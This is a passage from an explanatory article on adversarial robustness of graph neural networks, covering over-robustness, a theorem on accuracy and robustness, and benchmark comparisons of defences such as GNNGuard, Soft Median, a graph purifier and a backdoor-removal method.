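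*Revisiting Robustness* measures how often this happens on synthetic graphs of 1,000 nodes in two classes, with about as many neighbours per node as in Cora. A parameter K sets how far apart the two classes' features are. For each value of K, the researchers generated ten graphs and added 1,000 new nodes to each, one at a time. They then connected each new node to nodes of the other class and checked whether its most likely class changed.

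| K | Best accuracy, features only | Best accuracy, features and edges | Class changes after 1 added edge | After 3 | After as many as the node had | After two more than that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 90.3% | 11.2% | 53.8% | 60.0% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 46.8% | 55.4% | 99.4% |
| 1.5 | 76.5% | 93.1% | 6.8% | 38.2% | 49.1% | 92.9% |
| 2.0 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 28.8% | 39.6% | 80.5% |
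| 3.0 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 21.9% | 51.7% |
| 5.0 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

The row for K = 1 is close to the five-neighbour example, with 68% accuracy from features alone and 92% with the edges. Adding three edges in this case changes the most likely class of almost half the nodes. A model that passes a robustness test at that budget must give the less likely class for all those nodes.

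Every GNN in the study was over-robust to some degree. The study measured over-robustness as the share of a model's apparent robustness that lies beyond the point where the correct class has changed. For a GCN at K = 0.5, this share was 30.3% under a deliberately weak attack, which chose new neighbours that resembled the target, and 11.4% under Nettack. A weak attack makes over-robustness look larger because it takes more added edges to change the model's prediction.

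Over-robustness arises partly because a GNN normally does not use the known labels of a node's neighbours when making a prediction. Label propagation, an older method that spreads known labels along the edges, had the lowest over-robustness in the study. Adding it to the GCN at K = 0.5 reduced the share from 30.3% to 20.9% with no loss of test accuracy.

Nobody has a reference classifier for real graphs, so the evidence is indirect. For a GCN on Cora-ML, the median paper with a single citation kept its predicted class until the weak attack had made more than ten changes. Ten false citations alongside one real one very likely change the evidence about a paper's class, but the researchers only conjecture that the unchanged prediction is over-robustness.

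The study did not include adversarially trained models. They could well be more over-robust than ordinary ones, because training with PR-BCD rewards a model for keeping its original prediction for a node even after the attack has replaced the node's whole neighbourhood.

### A theorem without a trade-off

With these definitions, *Revisiting Robustness* proves that accuracy and robustness do not conflict for a node newly added to a graph. The theorem concerns a classifier f that minimises

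L(f) + λ [ λ₁ L_adv(f, g) + λ₂ L_over(f, g) ]

L is the probability of misclassifying the new node on the clean graph. L_adv is the probability that an attacker can find an adversarial graph for it, and L_over is the probability that an over-robust graph exists for it. The weights λ, λ₁ and λ₂ can be any non-negative numbers. According to the theorem, every minimiser is a Bayes classifier, so putting more weight on robustness never lowers clean accuracy.

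The proof is short:

1. By definition, no classifier has a lower clean error than the Bayes classifier.
2. The reference g is itself the Bayes classifier. A model that always agrees with g changes its answer exactly when g does, so L_adv and L_over are both zero.
3. Neither of these losses can be negative.
4. Any classifier that differs from g on more than a negligible share of graphs has a higher clean error and no lower robust loss, so it cannot be a minimiser.

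In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) had used the same strategy for independent examples such as photographs, but they did not consider over-robustness.

The result does not contradict Tsipras and colleagues, because it uses a different definition of an error. In their task, the attacker makes the weak features look like those of the other class, which also changes the Bayes classifier's answer, so the new definition no longer counts this as an attack. Likewise, the majority vote in the five-neighbour example has no adversarial loss under the new definition, although two swaps still reduce its agreement with the original labels to 33%.

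*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes two of the definitions of adversarial risk. One compares the prediction on the altered input with the correct class of the original input, while the other compares it with the correct class of the altered input. Under the second definition, a classifier that is always correct has zero adversarial risk. Experiments on Cora and similar graphs use the first because it needs only the labels in the dataset.

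The definition a defender should use depends on what the changed edges mean. *Revisiting Robustness* gives the example of an attacker who takes over an honest social media account and tries to stay undetected. The account has changed, and an over-robust model would miss the change. But a fraudster's account that adds links to honest accounts is still a fraudster's account, and a biology paper with false citations to economics papers is still about biology. In these cases the defender wants the original label, so the trade-off in the five-neighbour example is real.

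Even with the original labels, the trade-off is not inevitable. Suggala and colleagues prove that it disappears for independent examples if no permitted change alters the Bayes classifier's prediction. The table above suggests that graphs nearly meet this condition when K = 5. One added edge then changes the most likely class of 0.2% of nodes, so a robust model should lose almost no accuracy. The condition is far from met with K = 1 and a few edges per node.

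### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that the set of models considered includes the Bayes classifier, that ties between classes have probability zero and that every node in the training graph has a label. The Bayes classifier uses those labels when it classifies the new node. Standard GNNs take only features and edges as input, so they may be unable to represent this classifier, and the paper does not settle whether they can.

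It also covers a single new node. In the experiments of Gosch and colleagues, hundreds of test nodes share one budget, and on most graphs only 20 nodes per class are labeled for training.

Practical adversarial training also minimises a different objective, because it trains the model to predict the original label on every graph within the budget, including those to which the reference classifier would assign a different one. To exclude these graphs, a defender would need to know the reference classifier, which nobody does for Cora. An imperfect substitute would bring back the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. Suggala and colleagues show that if the reference is not the Bayes classifier, the clean loss pulls the model towards the Bayes classifier while the robust loss pulls it towards the reference.

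The result depends on including the clean loss. *Revisiting Robustness* gives the example of a two-class model that always predicts the opposite of the Bayes classifier. Both robust losses count only nodes that the model classifies correctly before the graph is perturbed. This model has no such nodes, so both robust losses are zero even though it is useless as a classifier.

Training also has to find the minimum, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. The synthetic graphs above are one reason for doubt, and *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) gives another. It proves upper bounds on the damage attacks can do to two kinds of GNN, and these bounds depend on the initial random weights and the number of training epochs. Starting with smaller weights tightens the bound, but making them too small could reduce clean accuracy. A trade-off can therefore come from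 the way a network learns, even where the data do not require one.

The remaining gap is limited data, since the theorem deals with expected losses over the true distribution, whereas training uses one graph. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) studies how well robustness carries over from training data to new data. One of its conditions tightens in proportion to (B + ε)², where B limits the size of the inputs and ε the size of the attack, so its guarantee weakens as attacks get larger. Tsipras and colleagues cite an earlier result in which robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning, even though a model trained on unlimited data could be both accurate and robust.

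But adversarial training can also raise clean accuracy when data is scarce. It did so when Tsipras and colleagues trained on a small part of MNIST, probably because it kept the model from relying on accidental patterns. The gain shrank as they added examples and became a loss with the full dataset. Similarly, GPRGNN lost clean accuracy more consistently where labels were plentiful.

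## How does it compare with defences that generate no attacks during training?

In a comparison on Cora, a defence that repairs the graph before prediction beat adversarial training under every attack, for four types of network, and lost slightly less clean accuracy. Defences that filter suspicious edges lose most of their lead under adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, although they look just as strong when the attacker ignores them. Robust averaging of neighbours withstands attacks nearly as well as the best adversarially trained model but loses about two points of clean accuracy.

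### Filtering suspicious edges

GNNGuard, a 2020 defence by Zhang and Zitnik, needs no attack steps during training. It assumes that real edges join similar nodes, so in every layer it computes the cosine similarity between a node's values and those of each neighbour. It then gives more weight to similar neighbours and none to very dissimilar ones. It also carries part of each layer's weights over to the next, so that the set of edges doesn't change abruptly.

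Paper P from the first section shows how a false edge can pass the filter. P contains both "gene" and "market", so its cosine similarity is 0.71 with every neighbour, whether the neighbour contains only "gene" or only "market". Similarity therefore can't distinguish the false citation to Q from the real ones. An attacker who knows about the filter can look for edges like this. That is consistent with the adaptive tests on Cora, where GNNGuard's lead over a GCN shrank from 12 points to 3.

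Filtering can also lower accuracy on clean data. In backdoor experiments by Yang and colleagues, Pubmed models trained with GNNGuard scored 1.7 to 4.8 points lower on clean nodes than undefended models.

Some filters need no training. *KCES* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2025) scores each edge by how much removing it changes a bound on the network's test error, then deletes the highest-scoring edges. This can be slow, because the basic algorithm builds and inverts a matrix with a row and a column for every node, and does so once per edge. On Pubmed that would mean about 44,000 inversions of a matrix with 389 million entries.

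### Robust averaging of neighbours

Soft Median, by Geisler and colleagues, keeps all the edges but reduces the influence of outliers. It finds the median of the values in a node's neighbourhood and gives each value a weight proportional to

e^(−distance from the median / T)

A small T keeps the result close to the median, while a large T gives the ordinary average.

Adding the edge C–E to the five-paper graph gives paper C three values to average: its own 0, B's 1 and E's −2. The ordinary average is −0.33, which misclassifies C as economics. The median is 0, and with T = 1 the weights are in the ratio 1 : 0.37 : 0.14. The weighted average is 0.06, which gives the correct class, biology. If the attacker also adds C–D, half of the four values come from false neighbours, and the defence fails because the result falls to −0.5.

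Lee and Park tested Soft Median on Cora with adaptive attacks. Its clean accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 79.4% for an ordinary GCN. With 25% of the edges changed, it scored 64.1% under LR-BCD and 60.0% under PR-BCD, while the GCN scored 51.2% and 46.9%. The best adversarially trained model, GPRGNN trained with PR-BCD, scored 68.5% and 61.1%. Soft Median therefore came within 1.1 percentage points of it under PR-BCD, without using simulated attacks in training.

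They also tested EvenNet, which is designed to ignore neighbours at odd distances. GPRGNN had learned a similar pattern when Gosch and colleagues trained it with PR-BCD. EvenNet scored 54.9% and 51.7% in the same two tests, about the same as an ordinary GPRGNN, so adversarial training must do more than make the network ignore odd distances.

### Repairing the graph before prediction

GPR-GAE, Lee and Park's own defence, is a purifier. It is a separate network that estimates how likely each edge is to be real and reweights the graph before an ordinary classifier uses it. Training runs for 2,000 epochs, each with four steps:

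1. Add random false edges, 1.5 times as many as there are real ones.
2. Hide a fifth of all the edges.
3. Give the remaining edges random weights, with the largest up to three times the smallest.
4. Update the purifier so that it scores real edges higher and false ones lower.

The purifier describes each node with eight filters. Seven are weighted sums over neighbours at different distances, as in GPRGNN, and the eighth uses only the node's own features. The purifier scores an edge from the descriptions of the two nodes it connects.

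Random changes work better for training a purifier than for training a classifier, because every false edge is an example of what the purifier has to detect. On a graph of Cora's size, each epoch provides about 7,900 of these examples.

At prediction time, the purifier replaces the edge weights with its scores, then scores the reweighted graph again, up to five times. Lee and Park prove that this process settles on a stable graph if each round multiplies the distance between any two nearby graphs by a factor below 1. The highest factor they measured on Cora was 0.40, so five rounds would leave about 1% of the original distance to the stable graph. They measured it on random perturbations, which may miss the worst case. The theorem also does not imply that the stable graph is the clean one.

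The table gives Lee and Park's results on Cora. They withheld the test papers from training and used adaptive attacks throughout. Each pair shows accuracy under LR-BCD, then PR-BCD. Adversarial training used a 20% budget and included self-training.

| Network and defence | Clean | 10% of edges | 25% of edges | 50% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, self-training only | 82.5 | 70.7 / 65.0 | 60.7 / 52.7 | 48.4 / 37.2 |
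| GCN, LR-BCD training | 80.5 | 70.4 / 63.8 | 62.8 / 51.1 | 52.6 / 33.4 |
| GCN, PR-BCD training | 80.3 | 69.5 / 64.0 | 61.6 / 51.7 | 51.7 / 34.6 |
| GCN, ordinary, with purifier | 79.4 | 75.9 / 75.6 | 74.1 / 69.7 | 72.5 / 61.3 |
| GCN, self-trained, with purifier | 81.6 | 78.5 / 77.3 | 76.6 / 69.0 | 75.0 / 60.8 |
| GAT, self-training only | 79.4 | 53.5 / 53.0 | 34.9 / 36.5 | 24.1 / 24.8 |
| GAT, LR-BCD training | 80.7 | 67.4 / 62.0 | 59.4 / 48.4 | 50.5 / 32.2 |
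| GAT, PR-BCD training | 78.8 | 65.2 / 62.1 | 50.6 / 51.2 | 38.1 / 39.0 |
| GAT, ordinary, with purifier | 76.0 | 71.3 / 71.8 | 69.0 / 65.1 | 67.1 / 59.9 |
| GAT, self-trained, with purifier | 79.4 | 74.9 / 74.0 | 72.8 / 69.3 | 71.7 / 60.5 |
| GPRGNN, self-training only | 81.1 | 68.5 / 65.5 | 60.2 / 51.8 | 51.9 / 36.8 |
| GPRGNN, LR-BCD training | 80.0 | 71.2 / 65.4 | 64.8 / 54.0 | 57.7 / 38.2 |
| GPRGNN, PR-BCD training | 79.5 | 73.2 / 68.0 | 68.5 / 61.1 | 62.8 / 48.5 |
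| GPRGNN, ordinary, with purifier | 81.6 | 77.4 / 77.0 | 76.4 / 70.6 | 75.6 / 64.2 |
| GPRGNN, self-trained, with purifier | 80.7 | 77.2 / 75.9 | 75.5 / 70.2 | 74.7 / 61.6 |
| APPNP, self-training only | 82.3 | 70.6 / 68.2 | 62.1 / 54.7 | 51.1 / 37.7 |
| APPNP, LR-BCD training | 82.4 | 71.5 / 66.8 | 63.4 / 54.0 | 54.4 / 35.6 |
| APPNP, PR-BCD training | 81.2 | 71.2 / 67.6 | 64.1 / 55.3 | 54.1 / 37.8 |
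| APPNP, ordinary, with purifier | 81.6 | 77.6 / 77.1 | 77.3 / 72.4 | 76.4 / 64.3 |
| APPNP, self-trained, with purifier | 82.5 | 79.6 / 77.3 | 77.9 / 71.4 | 76.5 / 65.2 |

For every network, the purifier did better than both kinds of adversarial training under all six attacks. An ordinary GPRGNN with the purifier beat GPRGNN trained with PR-BCD by 4.2 to 15.7 points. The purifier's benefit also depends less on the type of network, whereas adversarial training barely helps a GCN.

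The difference in clean accuracy is much smaller. The purifier lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points on average, and by 0.9 at most, compared with the same classifier without it. Adversarial training lowered it by 0.9 points on average compared with self-training, including the 1.6-point loss for GPRGNN. The margins of error are mostly between 1 and 2 points.

Some of the purifier's advantage comes from its larger training budget. The gaps are widest when the attacker changes 50% of the edges. That is more than twice the budget used in adversarial training, whereas the purifier trained on graphs with 150% extra edges. Lee and Park did not test adversarial training with a larger budget. At a 10% test budget, which both defences had trained for, the GPRGNN gap is 4 points under LR-BCD and 9 under PR-BCD.

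The purifier's lead also depends on how well the attacks work against it. Both attacks used gradients computed through the purifier, and Lee and Park tried eight loss functions and three block sizes to find strong settings. But an attack designed to exploit GPR-GAE's weaknesses, like the one that defeated SVD-GCN, would be a better test than a standard attack.

On OGB-arXiv, Lee and Park could not run an adaptive attack on the purifier because it needs too much memory. The defence's worst case on large graphs is therefore unmeasured, though they suggest that this difficulty could count as an advantage. They instead reused edge changes chosen to fool an ordinary GCN. The purifier raised the GCN's accuracy from 43.1% to 49.2% with 25% of the edges changed, and from 33.1% to 42.3% with 50% changed. Clean accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.1%. Adversarial training lost a similar amount on the same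 graph, between 1.0 and 2.4 points, so moving the defence into a separate network did not remove the trade-off.

### What the purifier costs to train

An epoch of purifier training takes one gradient pass, compared with 41 in an epoch of adversarial training, but each purifier pass is far larger. On a graph of Cora's size, scoring about 13,200 real and false edges in both directions takes roughly 28 billion multiplications, about 110 times as many as one forward pass through GPRGNN. By this count, an epoch of purifier training involves more arithmetic than an epoch of adversarial training. It may still finish sooner, because graphics cards do large dense multiplications quickly, while attack steps must run one after another. Lee and Park publish no running times.

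For OGB-arXiv, the purifier trains on a sample of 1% of the edges per epoch, which lets it run on a 24 GB card. It needs no labels, and one purifier can serve any classifier on the same graph, whereas adversarial training has to start again for each new classifier. But every prediction on a changed graph needs up to five rounds of purification first, while an adversarially trained model needs a single pass.

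### Defences in the 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues tested nine defences that generate no attacks during training. The table gives the share of targeted nodes that each model misclassified after an evasion attack changed one edge per target, averaged over seven attacks. The GCN row is the same average, calculated from their published rates.

| Defence | How it works | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Squirrel | Training time, Pubmed |
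|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GCN) | – | 26.7% | 25.4% | 30.6% | 38.9% | – |
| GNNGuard | Filters dissimilar neighbours | 7.4% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 31.4% | 4 s |
| GRAND | Trains on randomly altered copies | 16.3% | 20.5% | 20.4% | 4.4% | 93 s |
| RUNG | Ignores neighbours with very different values | 18.6% | 18.6% | – | 1.7% | 4,265 s |
| GARNET | Rebuilds the graph from its broad patterns | 18.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% | 13.0% | 26 s |
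| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between dissimilar nodes | 20.8% | 19.6% | 28.5% | – | – |
| GCORN | Limits how much a layer amplifies changes | 22.3% | 19.5% | – | 18.1% | 4,605 s |
| ElasticGNN | Tolerates large differences across a few edges | 22.5% | 21.3% | 22.2% | 15.6% | 9 s |
| NoisyGNN | Adds noise to hidden values | 23.7% | 27.0% | 16.1% | 57.4% | 2 s |
| RobustGCN | Gives less weight to uncertain hidden values | 26.8% | 22.0% | 31.4% | 26.3% | 6 s |

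On the three citation networks, with five changed edges per target, GNNGuard misclassified 17.6% of targets and RobustGCN misclassified 55.6%, averaged over evasion and poisoning attacks.

The two noise-based defences do poorly. RobustGCN is no better than an undefended GCN on Cora or Pubmed. NoisyGNN gives a clear improvement only on Pubmed and does much worse than the GCN on Squirrel. Each model has its own targets, so small differences between rows mean little.

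A low misclassification rate can also mean the model has stopped using the graph. On Chameleon, another network of Wikipedia pages with low homophily, GNNGuard misclassified no targets under any attack because it had deleted every edge.

These results are weak evidence of how the defences would perform against an attacker who knows them. The benchmark covers targeted attacks, most of which chose their edges by attacking a GCN, and includes none designed around each defence's mechanism. The attacks seem poorly suited to GRAND, since the simple baseline without gradients did the most damage in 26 of 30 tests on the citation networks. GNNGuard's lead is especially doubtful because much of it disappeared in the earlier adaptive tests.

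Ngo and colleagues excluded adversarial training from their benchmark because it requires a clean graph, which a defender facing poisoning may not have. The benchmark therefore can't be used to rank it against other defences. It does show that a defence can be slow to train even if it simulates no attacks, since RUNG took 71 minutes on Pubmed. Gosch and colleagues reported 10 seconds per epoch for adversarial training on OGB-arXiv, a graph nearly nine times as large. At that rate, 71 minutes is enough for over 400 epochs, although the hardware differed.

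### Backdoors and poisoned training data

PRAETORIAN, a defence by Yang and colleagues, is based on the idea that a backdoor trigger must strongly influence the node it is attached to. It hides each node's features, then scores the node on how well a network can reconstruct them from the surroundings and on how much its neighbours' predictions change. The reconstruction score is useful because repeated trigger patterns are easy to reconstruct. PRAETORIAN removes nodes with suspicious scores, then trains the classifier to avoid the attacker's chosen class on those nodes, a step called unlearning.

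The table averages four attacks on four datasets. Attack success is the share of triggered nodes that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 67.9% |
| GNNGuard | 35.1% | 66.4% |
| Outlier detection | 53.2% | 65.4% |
| RIGBD (looks for predictions that change when edges disappear) | 55.4% | 66.4% |
| Pruning edges between dissimilar nodes | 62.3% | 65.3% |
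| PRAETORIAN | 0.6% | 68.8% |

A model trained on the graphs before poisoning had a clean accuracy of 69.5%. PRAETORIAN also did little harm when there was no attack, lowering accuracy by 0.22 points on OGB-arXiv and by 0.04 points or less on the other three datasets.

Removing the suspicious nodes and retraining still left attack success at 66%, and unlearning was needed to lower it. Like adversarial training, unlearning has the model learn from attacked examples, but the examples come from the real attacker instead of a simulated search. Adaptive attackers did better against PRAETORIAN. Single-node triggers attached to nodes already in the target class succeeded up to 18.1% of the time, and on Cora, attackers who inserted many noisy trigger nodes succeeded more than 80% of the time.

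Yang and colleagues write that robust training is expensive and often lowers clean accuracy. They support the accuracy claim by citing the papers that introduced GNNGuard and RobustGCN. Neither method is adversarial training, though Jia and colleagues also list RobustGCN as such. Yang and colleagues also write that robust training can fail against adaptive triggers, citing a paper about whether GNNs need homophily. Their experiments include no adversarially trained model, so they do not test the claims about accuracy or adaptive triggers for adversarial training.

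The most direct evidence on adversarial training against poisoning is CoLAT's gain of 13 or 26 points when attackers falsified labels in Cora-ML. This does not show that training on simulated edge changes would stop a backdoor. A backdoor adds nodes with features the attacker chooses, and PR-BCD and LR-BCD cannot produce such graphs. The false labels also distort the simulated attack, which may delete a trigger's edge if that raises the loss on a victim's false label. The model then learns to predict the false label even without the trigger, which could weaken the backdoor but is itself an error.

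### When each defence is the better choice

If an attacker changes edges in a small citation network after training, the purifier currently looks like the best defence, provided the defender can run several rounds of purification before each prediction. Adversarial training makes more sense when predictions must be fast, but only with a network such as GPRGNN that can adjust how much weight it gives a node's neighbours. Soft Median suits a defender who wants to avoid both the repeated attacks of adversarial training and the purifier's extra network, and can accept a small loss of accuracy on clean data.

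GNNGuard is worth using if linked nodes resemble each other and attackers are unlikely to know about the filter. It is a poor choice for graphs like Squirrel and Chameleon.

On graphs as large as OGB-arXiv, there is not yet strong evidence for either adversarial training or the purifier. Adversarial training with LR-BCD helped APPNP but did little for GPRGNN, and the purifier has been tested only on edges chosen to attack another model. Both defences lowered accuracy on clean data.

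Adversarial training on edges and the purifier both treat the training graph as clean, which is a weakness if an attacker may have altered the training data. The purifier would even learn to score the attacker's edges as real. In that case, it is better to inspect the training data first, with PRAETORIAN for backdoors or CoLAT for false labels. A defender could also place a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier, but Lee and Park paired theirs only with ordinary and self-trained classifiers.
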